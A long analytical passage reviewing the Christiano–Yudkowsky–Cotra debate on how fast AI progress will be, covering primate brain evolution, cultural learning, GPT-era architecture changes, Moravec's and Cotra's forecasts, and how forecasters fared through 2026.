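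He thought elephants ruled out the idea that a bigger brain was enough. Their brains are several times as heavy as human ones, so they already carry the weight, and a few more synapses (the connections between neurons) would use only a tiny share of their energy. Large dinosaurs could also have supplied the energy for intelligence more easily than any ape. If size were enough, these animals should have become intelligent first. Since they didn't, he concluded that the hominids must have started with better neural algorithms, which had evolved in the meantime and made extra neurons worth having.

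Christiano guessed that the difference between chimpanzees and humans was primarily the number of neurons, along with more of the same changes that primates had already been undergoing. He said that elephants need big brains to run big bodies. Birds show that a small brain that uses little energy can be clever, yet most animals don't have one, so he reasoned that an animal that could support intelligence won't necessarily evolve it. He also pointed out that brains have been growing faster and faster in both primates and birds. He expected that elephants would have become intelligent too, given tens of millions of years or perhaps 100 million, but that primates got there first, beating the birds "by a hair".

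Yudkowsky said his theory of better algorithms predicted the faster growth in the cleverer animals. Christiano agreed, provided chimpanzees and birds have the good algorithms too. He argued that chimpanzees are about as clever as animals get, so whatever makes humans special was probably well under way before the human and chimpanzee lines split. Otherwise there are two exceptional events to explain, one right after the other.

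Cotra then noticed that Yudkowsky had argued for an innovation somewhere between dinosaurs and humans but not for one between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky replied that his model didn't require the second in the same way. He still expected that many gene variants affecting the brain's wiring had spread while hominid brains were growing, because he didn't think synapses scaled that well by themselves. But he held this less firmly, and said a paper dating such variants would be worth looking for if it could change people's minds.

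The next morning Cotra applied this point to AI. If the crucial innovation came long before humans, its counterpart might be the invention of neural networks in the 1960s or of backpropagation, the standard method of training them, in the 1980s. She asked why it should be placed in the future. This seems to be the most damaging point anyone made in the exchange, because an early innovation followed by a long period of growth is roughly Christiano's account of AI. The human case is then evidence only that growth can eventually have enormous effects, which he never denied.

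Christiano had another reason to think brain size mattered. People with larger brains do slightly better on intelligence tests. He extrapolated this relation to a chimpanzee's brain size and got a gap of about four standard deviations, which would put a chimpanzee level with a person whose IQ is 40. He had expected chimpanzees to be far less intelligent than this extrapolation predicts, and was surprised that they weren't, if one allows for modest human adaptations to culture.

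He didn't show his working, but a rough calculation gives a similar figure. Brain volume varies among people with a standard deviation of about 10%, and ten successive cuts of 10% would shrink a brain to about a third of its size. Carl Shulman put the correlation between brain volume and ability at 0.3 to 0.4, so ten standard deviations of size correspond to three or four of ability. Shulman also cited a genetic correlation of 0.24, which gives a gap of about two and a half standard deviations.

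Yudkowsky thought the comparison was plainly wrong. He suggested that most people with an IQ of 40 have suffered some kind of damage and are not scaled-down versions of other people. He also said that what humans do was "not just scaled-up chimpstuff". The estimate also extrapolates a weak relation far beyond the range in which anyone has measured it. At most it shows that size could account for a very large difference.

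Shulman suggested reasons why large animals might benefit little from intelligence. He said that intelligence correlates with job success at 0.6 or more for scientists and doctors, but at only about 0.2 in repetitive manual jobs. An animal that has no hands and grazes all day presumably has even less use for it. If the correlation for elephants or orcas is 0.05 to 0.1, intelligence would benefit them 4 to 10 times less than it benefits people. However, an elephant weighs about 40 times as much as a person. Energy use rises with roughly the three-quarters power of weight, so an elephant uses about 16 times as much energy, and a clever brain would take a correspondingly smaller share of it. On these figures, the benefits of intelligence should still have outweighed the energy it required, and Shulman admitted that he didn't find his explanations fully satisfying.

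He had better evidence about the brains themselves. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues had counted neurons across species and found that brain mass rises with about the 1.6th power of the number of neurons in rodents, but only about the 1.1th power in primates. A tenfold increase in neurons therefore makes a rodent's brain 40 times heavier and a primate's about 13 times heavier. A capuchin monkey's brain weighs 52 grams and has more than three times as many neurons in its cortex as the 76-gram brain of a capybara, the largest rodent. Elephants have about three times as many neurons as people, but 98% of them are in the cerebellum, perhaps to control the trunk, and the human cortex has three times as many as the elephant's. Yudkowsky was right that something let primates gain more from extra brain size, but it looks more like an improvement in hardware than in algorithms,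 and it long predates humans.

More recent research fits this picture fairly well. In 2024 Thomas Püschel and colleagues analysed seven million years of hominin fossils and found that brains had grown gradually within each species, with no sign of abrupt leaps between species. Geneticists have identified a few genes that exist only in the human line, among them ARHGAP11B and NOTCH2NL, which increase the supply of cells that produce cortical neurons. When researchers put ARHGAP11B into marmoset fetuses, the animals' cortex grew larger and more folded. This supports Yudkowsky's belief that a small genetic change can have a large effect on the brain, but the effect is mainly to add neurons, as Christiano would expect. Another such gene, SRGAP2C, slows the maturing of synapses and increases their density, so wiring changed as well. Yudkowsky had also said that the prefrontal cortex, the region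 most associated with planning, grew twice as fast as the rest, but specialists still disagree about that. By some counts it holds the same share of cortical neurons in humans as in other primates.

### Geniuses and cheetahs

Yudkowsky returned to human intelligence twice more that autumn. On 1 October he extended his argument about Steve Jobs's missing successor to people in general. He argued that humans are the only general intelligences we can study, and that their brains have almost exactly the same design. If small differences in design led to small differences in results, the twentieth century should have had many people 90% as good as the mathematician John von Neumann. Yudkowsky knew of none. He didn't see how gradualists could set this aside as a different subject while drawing conclusions about AGI from aeroplanes. He imagined a sceptic asking whether gradualism was like claiming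 that a coin always lands heads on "Heady" occasions, which are identified partly by looking at the coin.

Christiano had already said that he saw no conflict. He expected progress in a technology to resemble past progress in that technology, which implies nothing about how much people vary. The argument also counts partly against Yudkowsky's position. If the distance from an ordinary person to von Neumann is large, AI has further to go between the two, so the world has more time with AIs of middling ability. Yudkowsky noticed this himself in another conversation with Ngo. He had come to think that selection over the last few thousand years might have changed human cognition more than he once believed, and he called this a more gradualist line of thought because it widened the range that AI would have to cross.

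Yudkowsky's other attempt, in early November, was about why investors might ignore the right technology until too late. Brains produce general intelligence, which can make almost anything in large enough amounts but isn't much use in a race in small ones. A thousand years ago cheetahs were still faster than any human with any machine. A cheetah owner with the foresight of a modern fund manager, free to copy whatever worked in other species, would have envied the falcons and gone on improving muscles and tendons. He would have had no reason to look at humans until they were almost ready to build cars, by which time they also ruled the planet. Yudkowsky suggested that investors might similarly put large sums into profitable robots while the branch of research that leads to AGI stays small and unprofitable until just before the end. If AI followed the human pattern exactly, it would become able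 to build better robots about an hour before it could take over the world. He didn't think an hour was the most likely figure for AI, but said that this was what had happened historically.

Once the two of them had eventually agreed on what each part of the story stood for, Christiano accepted almost all of it but objected that it left out the only step he cared about, AI doing the engineers' work. Cheetahs correspond to robots, and the natural selection of cheetahs to the engineers who tinker with robots. Humans are very good at breeding animals, so the puzzle would be why the cheetahs' owner didn't employ some humans as breeders. Natural selection has no way to make use of that skill, but engineers can use AI in their work, and Christiano expected mediocre general AI to be "spectacularly valuable" for research and development years before it could take over. His argument therefore required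 early AIs to be good assistants to people who design robots or, better still, AIs, even if they weren't yet good robots.

Yudkowsky said that a world where AI was replacing humans at designing robots sounded to him as if it was about to end or already had. He and Christiano also disagreed about smaller amounts of general intelligence. Christiano thought human brains were already better than other animals' at nearly everything, including moving a body. He would bet on an elephant with a human brain, given time to practise, to beat an ordinary elephant in a contest without tools. Yudkowsky found this so strange that he wondered whether it was their real disagreement.

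So far, investment in AI has followed the pattern Christiano expected. Language models, the most general systems available, attracted far more investment than factory robots did, and one of their first big uses was helping programmers, including those who build AI. Yudkowsky could reply that language models, like cheetahs, lack G, and that no AI has it yet. Judging that reply requires some idea of what G is.

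### Was it culture?

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on AI risk, suggested on 28 September that the two camps explained human progress differently. In one account, hominids came upon a core of general reasoning and went from sorting bananas to building spaceships. In the other, their brains merely reached the point at which culture could accumulate, and the accumulated culture led to spaceships.

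Christiano's version of the second story explains why the takeoff began with humans. His best guess was that people were clever enough to build a civilisation over a few hundred thousand years, about as long as natural selection needed to improve their brains noticeably. If culture had developed more slowly, a cleverer successor species would have overtaken them, and if it had developed faster, a less clever ancestor would have built a civilisation first. On this account, the human level of intelligence is simply where cultural progress happened to overtake biological evolution, much as he expected AI research to overtake human research.

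Experiments give the cultural explanation a good deal of support. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did far better than the chimpanzees at learning from others and understanding what others meant, but no better at reasoning about space, quantities and causes. Chimpanzees do have some capacity for cultural learning, though. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues reported in 2024 that none of 66 chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary had worked out a three-step puzzle box in three months, and that 14 of them learned it after the researchers trained two animals to demonstrate. The human advantage in culture may have begun as a difference of degree. It is also hard to separate from the advantage in reasoning, since both seem to have started growing rapidly at about the same time, and a few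 individual scientists have contributed enormously to the knowledge people pass down.

The fullest argument that the human leap has no bearing on AI is Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). The "sharp left turn" is Soares's name for a sudden gain in an AI's generality that its alignment doesn't survive. Pope compares learning within a lifetime to genetic evolution. Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, so only changes in the genes carry over. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years, while natural selection makes one. Once people could teach their children, some of that learning survived. Even if only one part in 10,000 did, culture would change about 100,000 times as fast as genes.

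In this account, individual brains could improve quite smoothly, and the explosion came from starting to use a vast amount of learning that had previously been wasted. Pope argues that AI developers waste nothing comparable. They put most of their computing power into training one large model, rather than spreading it over millions of small ones that they delete after recording a slight preference for some. They start each new model from scratch, but it typically uses so much more computing power than the last that reusing the old work would add only modestly to the pace. Pope doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, because AI might speed up AI research or gather its own training data much faster than people can. But he expects either process to be less abrupt than the human one and easier to experiment on beforehand.

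The argument is strong against inferring the speed of AI progress from human prehistory, but weaker as a claim that AI wastes no learning. A language model can pick up a new task during a conversation, but its network normally keeps none of this afterwards, a little like an animal whose learning dies with it. Models also process a lot of text. Google said in October 2025 that its products were processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens (words or parts of words) a month, dozens of times as many as in the published training sets of big models. Most of that text probably has little to teach, and companies already feed some of it back into training. Still, an efficient way for models to keep learning from their work and pool the results might be a threshold like the one humans crossed with culture, though a factor of dozens is far smaller than the factor of a billion in Pope's account. On 5 November,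 Yudkowsky described to Holden Karnofsky a sketch of how the world might end, which began with an innovation that suddenly made continual learning work.

Ngo had made a similar argument to Pope's when he spoke with Yudkowsky in 2021. He said he had found "humans foomed, so AIs will too" fairly compelling until he looked into the details, which included a sharp cultural shift that AI training wouldn't repeat. Yudkowsky replied that AI would have sharp transitions of its own. AIs can perhaps be enlarged at will or merged, for instance, while brains can't. He thought people call the human threshold a one-off only because they know that story in detail, and that AI's story sounds simpler because nobody knows it yet. Ngo answered that humans had nobody to learn from, and would have picked up culture gradually from a cleverer species living alongside them. AI can learn from humans in this way,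 he argued, and people will fill in whatever it can't yet do, which should make most thresholds less sharp. That is a good reason to expect smooth progress until AI no longer needs the help.

### Did GPT-3 lack a core?

Yudkowsky named one observation that could settle part of the question before the end. If the GPT models stopped improving with size and needed a new architecture (the network's basic design) to get much further, that would suggest that humans, too, differ from their ancestors in kind. He said that such innovations have to be few in evolution and can have large effects. Christiano was willing to suppose that one improvement separated humans from ancestors with brains a third the size, and that it was as large as the step from the LSTM, an earlier design for processing text, to the transformer. In return, he wanted Yudkowsky to accept about ten such improvements further back.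 Yudkowsky asked about 27 and 243 instead of one and ten. Christiano said sure, but then added that 27 wasn't plausible. He had put the transformer's advantage at about threefold, and 27 threefold gains multiply to more than seven trillion.

Christiano and Yudkowsky both thought GPT-3 didn't really understand what was going on and expected later models to overcome this well before the end. Christiano didn't believe any core was missing. He expected models to "gracefully glide up" to human level with more layers, routine tweaks and perhaps a different loss, which is the score that training tries to reduce. GPT-3's loss measured how badly it predicted the next word. Yudkowsky expected the fix to need a big architectural innovation. He was reluctant to say which, because he didn't want anybody to build it, but he offered to judge any ideas Christiano named.

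| Change that Christiano named | Yudkowsky's verdict in September 2021 |
|---|---|
| Looking up relevant passages in a much longer text, in place of the transformer's usual attention | Borderline; big if the model could handle 100 times as much text |
| Layers that solve an optimisation problem internally | Big |
| Reusing the network's activity from one stretch of text in the next, with shared weights | Not large compared with Transformer-XL, an existing design |
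| Random internal actions, trained by reinforcement | Sounds large, if he had understood it |
| Mixture of experts, which sends each word to a few of many sub-networks | Tempted to say small, though in a sense a large move |

Christiano pointed out that by these standards big changes were already happening more than once a year, so counting them couldn't distinguish the two views. Yudkowsky agreed that big changes are easy to find but said they rarely make a big difference, which was why dinosaurs hadn't foomed. Christiano then suggested probably the best test in the exchange. Researchers had measured how transformers improve with size and computing power, and he asked whether the models that mattered would stay near the resulting curves, helped by tweaks worth at most 10 or 100 times the computing power, or be radically better.

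Judged by the table, models changed in both small and large ways over the next five years. Those whose designs are public are still recognisably transformers, many with mixtures of experts. GPT-3 could take in about 2,000 tokens at a time. By 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 could take in a million, well past Yudkowsky's factor of 100, though engineers achieved this mostly by making ordinary attention more efficient.

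Reinforcement learning on reasoning, the trial-and-error training behind o1 and R1, is the difficult case. It makes the written steps that led to correct answers more likely. The training changes the score but keeps the network's architecture, which is close to what Christiano had allowed for when he mentioned a different loss. But each written step is also a random choice that affects the next one, and training reinforces the choices that work out. This is at least related to the fourth row of the table, which Yudkowsky had called large. Because the steps appear as text outside the network, neither man's description fits exactly.

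The size of the gain is awkward for Christiano. DeepSeek applied the method to a model it had already trained, at a small fraction of the original cost, and the model's score on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from 16% to 71%. Yudkowsky's argument about chimpanzees predicts that a cheap change can have a large effect like this. However, the gains were greatest in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, and much smaller in fields such as ordinary writing. The change from chimpanzees to humans, by contrast, helped most with things that nobody had been selected for. Researchers at Tsinghua University also found in 2025 that the original models solved at least as many problems as the retrained ones when allowed many attempts at each. In the models they tested, the training had mostly made existing ability more reliable. Longer training may do more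 than that, but the result looks more like gradual improvement than the sudden appearance of a core of general intelligence.

By 2026 the successors of these models were proving theorems that mathematicians hadn't been able to prove. In 2021 Yudkowsky had doubted that a system without general intelligence could do science as well as even a fairly dull human. He considered mathematics shallower than science, so theorems would impress him less than a new technology. He also described one way he might be wrong, though it would have greatly surprised him. A machine might be a skilful scientist while remaining quite shallow, by having 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute where a person has one deep thought an hour. A model that writes many pages of working on one problem, much of it false starts, looks rather like that.

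## Trend extrapolation against deep models as ways of forecasting

Christiano and Yudkowsky could draw opposite lessons from the same fossils or Go ratings, partly because they disagreed about how to predict the future. On 21 September, Yudkowsky said he was objecting to "a whole style of thought that never works", rather than accusing Christiano of a technical error in one step of an argument. Christiano believed his style worked better than the alternatives.

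### What each of them did with a graph

Christiano started from trends that people had measured for years, such as how many operations a dollar buys, how much computing power a fixed task requires, or how test scores rise with model size. He extended these trends, taking into account how fast money and people were entering the field. To forecast scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, he would eyeball how they improved with model size, consider how much companies would really scale up their models, and allow for scores on hard problems staying flat for a while before rising. He thought extrapolation had done so well historically that the best quick test of a prediction was whether it extended a trend, and how far. He expected to beat even superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, on machine learning questions.

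Yudkowsky accepted that extrapolating trends sometimes works, and he had seen people predict the boom in solar power from graphs. Later that week he said more exactly that it works when the quantity follows a steady trend, the forecaster knows what reaching a certain level would mean, and that level isn't far off compared with the length of the record. In other cases, he thought that trends were surface effects of deeper causes and would break when those causes changed.

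Yudkowsky's favourite example was the futurist Ray Kurzweil. According to Yudkowsky's dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Kurzweil had forecast that a $1,000 computer would match a human brain in 2023 and have ten billion times its power by 2049. At a talk in about 2004, Yudkowsky asked him whether the graph would break once AIs thousands of times faster than people were designing the chips. Kurzweil answered that their faster research was what would keep Moore's Law on track. Yudkowsky thought this was backwards, because human thinking produces Moore's Law and the pace should change if something else takes over the thinking. An AI that did 18 months of chip research a thousand times as fast would finish in about 13 hours. It would still have to wait for somebody to build the factory, so the deeper model predicts a break in the graph but not its size.

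Yudkowsky also complained that extrapolators can always find a trend that fits afterwards. He said that if the world ended as he expected and anyone survived, someone might fit a hyperbola to the last three years of data and announce that nothing had departed from trend. He imagined people with Christiano's outlook watching human ancestors five million, one million and 20,000 years ago. He thought they would have dismissed brains the first two times, and the third time would have said that handaxes didn't compare with livers and wasp stings.

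Christiano replied that the acceleration was visible long before the end. Brains had been growing unusually fast for millions of years and culture had been speeding up for hundreds of thousands, so he thought it was basically obvious by 20,000 years ago that something enormous was only tens of thousands of years away. Yudkowsky doubted that he himself could have predicted this without hindsight. When Cotra asked whether he thought Christiano would have extended that trend, Yudkowsky said he mostly suspected that Christiano would have picked a different, less informative one.

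That suspicion is difficult to dispel, because a graph doesn't show whether it is the right one to extrapolate. Somebody extrapolating from prehistory could have chosen brain size, population or the variety of tools, and would have needed a theory of what mattered to choose among them. Christiano's theory was that progress is smooth in whatever many people are working to improve. He too was therefore relying on a model of causes, though one which implies that most trends will continue.

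### Moravec's two dates

Both men cited the roboticist Hans Moravec's forecasting as evidence for their own views. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated how much computation the retina does and scaled this up to the whole brain, arriving at 10 teraops, or 10 trillion operations a second. He then extended the graph of computing power and wrote that, if progress kept up its pace, a $10 million supercomputer would reach this speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would reach it by 2030. This requires the price to fall 10,000-fold between the two dates, halving every 18 months.

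Yudkowsky remembered Moravec's book as predicting human-level AI in about 2010 or 2012, and Christiano remembered 2030. They looked up the passage during the chat and found both dates. Christiano pointed out that Moravec had also predicted human equivalence in 40 years and robots with superhuman reasoning in 50. Yudkowsky guessed that he had ignored the later date on first reading because a supercomputer with a human-level mind in 2010 should have disrupted the trend on every graph well before 2030. Cotra thought Moravec had deliberately chosen the cheap machine because researchers would need to experiment with such computers, though she recalled that critics had wanted him to model this explicitly.

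| | Supercomputer | Personal computer |
|---|---|---|
| Price of 10 teraops | $10 million | $1,000 |
| Moravec's date for the hardware | Before 2010 | By 2030 |
| When the hardware came | 2008, by Yudkowsky's count | About 2017, with a $699 graphics card |
| Implied date for humanlike AI | About 2010 | About 2030 |
| How that date looks in December 2026 | Far too early | Close to many current forecasts |

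By the first threshold, Moravec's forecast supports Yudkowsky's point, because he got the graph almost exactly right but was badly wrong about what he wanted to know. By the second, he may turn out to have been only a few years off when forecasting four decades ahead, which would make him one of the best forecasters of his time, as Christiano suggested.

But the second threshold vindicates the date more than the method. Cheap hardware arrived more than a decade early, largely because of video games, and nobody got a humanlike mind to run on it. Moravec's calculation also left out the computation needed for training. GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train, so a 10-teraop machine would have needed more than 300 years. Christiano admitted that the basic method didn't make much sense in advance, and that it gave a sane answer only if one odd assumption cancelled another. Yudkowsky's complaint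 about hindsight seems fair here. People who remember the 2030 forecast can count the book as a success for trend extrapolation, but readers in 1988 had no good reason to prefer that date.

Yudkowsky later argued in the dialogue that Moravec's forecast went wrong because the arrival of AGI depends on three things: the computing power available, knowledge of how to build minds, and the computing power needed at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph of the first but knew almost nothing about the other two. If his estimate of the computing power required was wrong by a factor of 1,000, an 18-month doubling time would move the date by 15 years.

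### Can a vague forecaster have a track record?

Christiano objected most strongly to Yudkowsky's claim that history had already discredited people who reasoned as Christiano did. He offered to forecast almost anything Yudkowsky chose, including benchmark scores, wages, the size of industries and the price of computing, and to let Yudkowsky bet against him. Yudkowsky mostly declined, explaining, "I don't think I know a lot about the before-end-of-days." He said he would extend the trend too if the question was whether Moore's Law would hold for three more years.

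Christiano answered that in that case there was no track record to discuss. If two methods give the same forecasts for everything until the end, nothing that happens earlier can show that one is better. Yudkowsky's best example, AlphaGo, didn't help him much. He asked whether Christiano had said beforehand that its victory was on trend, but Yudkowsky hadn't predicted it either. Superforecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance against Lee Sedol, and Yudkowsky had not disagreed. He became nervous only in the last days before the match, when he suggested that a friend buy their way out of a bet.

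Christiano was right that Yudkowsky would need forecasts of his own to show that he forecasts better. Yudkowsky also made a weaker claim that doesn't require them, which is that extrapolators think the world is more predictable than it is. Suppose Christiano gave ranges for 20 trends and was 90% sure of each. About two outcomes should fall outside their ranges. If eight did, he would be badly overconfident, since independent bad luck would produce that many misses less than once in a thousand tries. Nobody had collected such a record for Christiano in 2021, so Yudkowsky was asserting the overconfidence without having measured it.

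Yudkowsky offered one general prediction, that the time AI takes to go from barely managing a task to beating the best humans would keep getting shorter, as it had from chess to Go. But he expected that collecting the data would not settle the disagreement. Yudkowsky would say that the times were shrinking as he had predicted, Christiano would say that he was extending the same trend himself, and each would think the other was claiming his forecast. Each believed that the present looked much as his own theory implied.

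Christiano found it odd that Yudkowsky could know one deep truth about AGI that would take everyone else by surprise, but no other such facts about the world. He asked whether there were other examples of surface trends that gave way to predictable deep changes. Yudkowsky replied only that things break above trend unpredictably, and that in 2015 he could not have said Go would do so.

Cotra didn't believe that Yudkowsky's views were as vague as he claimed. He presented himself as open to more possibilities than Christiano, but he was more confident that powerful AGI would come soon, which is a narrower view. She thought that if the two disagreed about 2030, they should also disagree somewhat about the years before it. She also overstated his position, putting his chance of doom by 2030 at more than two-thirds, a misunderstanding that Bensinger later corrected. But Yudkowsky had bet the economist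 Bryan Caplan that the world would end by 2030, at odds that Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) describes as 50-50.

Someone can reasonably be sure of an outcome without knowing how it will come about. A beginner who plays a chess grandmaster can expect to lose without being able to predict a single move, but can't say that the game will be over by move 30 without knowing something about how such games go. Yudkowsky's confidence that AGI would arrive and be dangerous is like the prediction of a loss, and his bet with Caplan is like the prediction about move 30.

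Made-up numbers can illustrate what Cotra was asking for. Suppose one person gives AGI by 2030 a 50% chance and another gives it 10%. Suppose both think some milestone in 2028 has an 80% chance of happening if AGI arrives by 2030 and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The first person should then expect the milestone with 50% probability and the second with 26%, so they could bet on it. They would agree about the milestone only if they thought it was equally likely whether or not AGI arrives by 2030.

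Yudkowsky could therefore be consistent if AGI comes with almost no visible signs, and he did believe something close to that. But then his early date must rest on something other than watching AI progress, and he never explained in the chats what that was. His own dialogue makes the date harder to defend. In it he argues that hardly anyone correctly predicts when a new technology will arrive until it is about two years away, and he somewhat reluctantly quotes a forecast he made in 1999, as a teenager. He had written that the most realistic date for an AI that improved itself beyond human level was 2020, with a nanotechnology war before 2015. Cotra's point leaves his dates without much support, though it doesn't refute his picture of takeoff.

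### The quarrel over biological anchors

In 2020 Cotra had written the best-known attempt to use trends to predict when transformative AI would arrive. Her report for Open Philanthropy, which Christiano helped with, starts from several guesses, or "biological anchors", about how much computation it would take to train an AI that could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One anchor is based on the computation a human brain does, and another on all the computation done by animal brains during evolution. Cotra weighted the anchors, estimated how fast better algorithms would lower the requirement, and projected how much computing power people could afford. The predicted date is when the falling requirement meets the rising supply. Her model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

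Yudkowsky's dialogue, published in December 2021, treats this as a more elaborate version of Moravec's mistake. In it, a character called OpenPhil defends the report against a character called Eliezer, who replies that brains and AIs use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, he argues, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year when computers could first be supplied with 20 watts. The dialogue also cites Platt's Law, a half-joking rule that AI forecasters always put strong AI 30 years away, and notes that the 2020 report had settled on about 2050.

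Karnofsky published a reply on 23 December, according to MIRI's index. He said he would take the argument about watts seriously if AI systematically improved as it used more power, and if it had reached insect-like abilities when using about as much power as an insect. He thought both conditions were roughly true of computation. This is a good answer because it makes the comparison between brains and machines depend on evidence about machines. He also said that his median was 40 years away and that others had used the report to reach medians of 15 years or less, so using it didn't commit anyone to Platt's Law.

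Karnofsky's main defence was that Yudkowsky had misread the report's purpose. He said it describes one expensive route to transformative AI, and by the time people can afford that route, somebody will plausibly have taken it or found a cheaper one. The report's date is therefore a soft upper limit, not a prediction. Yudkowsky had anticipated this argument, but he doubted that the route would work at all and suspected that the exact GPT design would level off not very far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought that something close to that design probably would work.

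An upper limit is easier to defend than a date. But in one passage Karnofsky quotes, Cotra says it is most reasonable to read her probabilities as "a rough central estimate", because she thought the errors in each direction roughly balanced. Yudkowsky was therefore attacking a reading she had endorsed, at least provisionally.

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky also judged Moravec's 1988 forecast by different standards. Karnofsky took it to mean human-level AI between 2010 and 2020 and called it impressively good, since most people at the time would have said that human-level AI was nowhere near. Yudkowsky compared it with what happened in those years, and by that standard a forecast can be much better than common opinion and still be useless to someone who has to act in a particular year.

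By 2026 the 2050s looked much too late. Cotra had already moved her median to 2040 in 2022. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) traces most of the error to her estimate of how fast better algorithms make training more efficient. Cotra had assumed about 30% a year, and the research group Epoch AI later measured about 200%. Over ten years, training becomes 14 times as efficient at the first rate and 59,000 times as efficient at the second. If AGI requires a trillion times the starting amount of effective computing power, and actual computing power grows 3.6-fold a year (Epoch's figure), reaching AGI takes about 18 years with Cotra's rate for algorithms and about 12 with Epoch's.

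Cotra had relied mainly on a study of ImageNet, an image-recognition test. The computing power needed for a fixed result on it had halved every 16 months, an efficiency improvement of about 68% a year. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark. Extending the ImageNet trend unchanged would have been more accurate, though still too slow. ImageNet was also the wrong trend to use, because researchers had already made many of the easy improvements on it, and progress at the frontier was faster. Christiano made a similar mistake in September 2021, when he predicted that the computing power required for most tasks would fall by less than half each year.

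Alexander gives each side part of the credit. Progress had come from more computing power and measurable gains in efficiency, as Cotra assumed, and no new paradigm had made her calculation irrelevant. John Crox, who published a report card on Davidson's later version of the model, put Epoch's figures into it and got AGI in 2030. But Yudkowsky had argued that AGI would come before the 2050s either way, because people would find something better first if deep learning was going to take that long. Deep learning turned out to be fast enough, so he was right about the direction of the error for a reason he hadn't expected to apply.

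*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* (2026) is less generous to Cotra. It argues that models that reason at length before answering are just the sort of change Yudkowsky had in mind. GPT-5 probably took only a little more than twice as much computation to train as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. So a large part of the recent progress came from something Cotra's model didn't track. Alexander had considered the same change and thought it too small to count as a new paradigm. Yudkowsky had declined to name the innovations he expected, so nobody can check which reading he would have accepted in 2021.

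That essay also objects to the anchor based on evolution, because nematode worms account for over 90% of the computation in it. How much thinking nematodes have done has no obvious bearing on how people will build AI. Alexander replies in effect that the strange anchors cancelled out, since the model gives nearly the same date with only the most plausible one. This defends the result, but a reader in 2020 couldn't have known which anchors would turn out to have little effect on it.

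### How forecasters have done since

Most recent forecasts of AI have underestimated progress, as Cotra's did. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. What they promised in six months generally took six to 18 months.

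| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
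| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had tried to extrapolate trends, and he was more bullish than most of the people he compared himself with. He explains that AI progress sped up in 2024, and that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether it would continue at the faster rate or return to the slower one. He often forecast something in between, but the faster rate continued. He also misread the shape of the curves. On a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% on a test is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so scores can rise from low to very high in only a year or two.

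This is good evidence that extrapolating a steep trend works better than cautiously assuming it will soon flatten. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky, who said extrapolators would miss upward breaks that had a new cause. The faster trend began with an upward break around the time that companies learned to train models to reason. But he hadn't said when this break would come or how large it would be, and once it had happened, the people who extended the new trend did well. Todd's list also has few forecasters who worked from an explicit theory of what drives progress. The closest example is probably *AI 2027*, a scenario that combined trends with a model of AI speeding up its own research. Events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as it described, making it one of the most accurate forecasts Todd examined.

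Trend-followers had a clearer success in predicting how well AI would forecast. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they had long expected AI to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. By November 2026, AI systems equalled or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found humans and AI about level. A team of ten professionals from the forecasting site Metaculus outscored the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, far too little to rule out chance, although four of the professionals beat every individual bot.

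The question met all three of Yudkowsky's conditions for a safe extrapolation, because there was a record to extend, everyone understood the threshold, and the threshold was close. Even so, the forecast depended on which record was extended. In Wilson's series, the bots trailed the professionals by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024, 8.9 in the fourth, 17.7 in the first quarter of 2025 and 20 in the second. Anyone who extended that series would have expected the bots to fall further behind, but by the spring of 2026 they had nearly caught up.

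## The search for a bet: EfficientZero and the Mathematical Olympiad

A bet would have settled part of the dispute over track records, because Yudkowsky and Christiano would each have had to write down a number before the event. Christiano had offered to bet on almost anything Yudkowsky chose. On 21 September 2021, Christiano and colleagues spent more than an hour looking for a suitable bet but did not find one.

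### Why nobody could find one

Yudkowsky and Christiano kept arriving at the same forecasts. Both started from what a good superforecaster would say and were reluctant to depart from it. Before betting on MATH, a set of competition problems, Yudkowsky wanted to know that Christiano's number wasn't just the one Yudkowsky himself would have read off the same graph. In *Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky suggested that betting would be easier if they couldn't see the graph and knew only the values for, say, 2010 and 2011. That might have worked, since they disagreed about how often trends break, and seeing ten years of data removes much of that disagreement. But as Yudkowsky admitted, they would also have had to know little about the field.

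He thought his view would be visible only across many trends at once, so he wanted something like cheap insurance against a collection of them breaking upwards. Cotra turned this into a proposal to choose a basket of benchmarks and bet on whether more than a certain number would beat their trends within two or three years.

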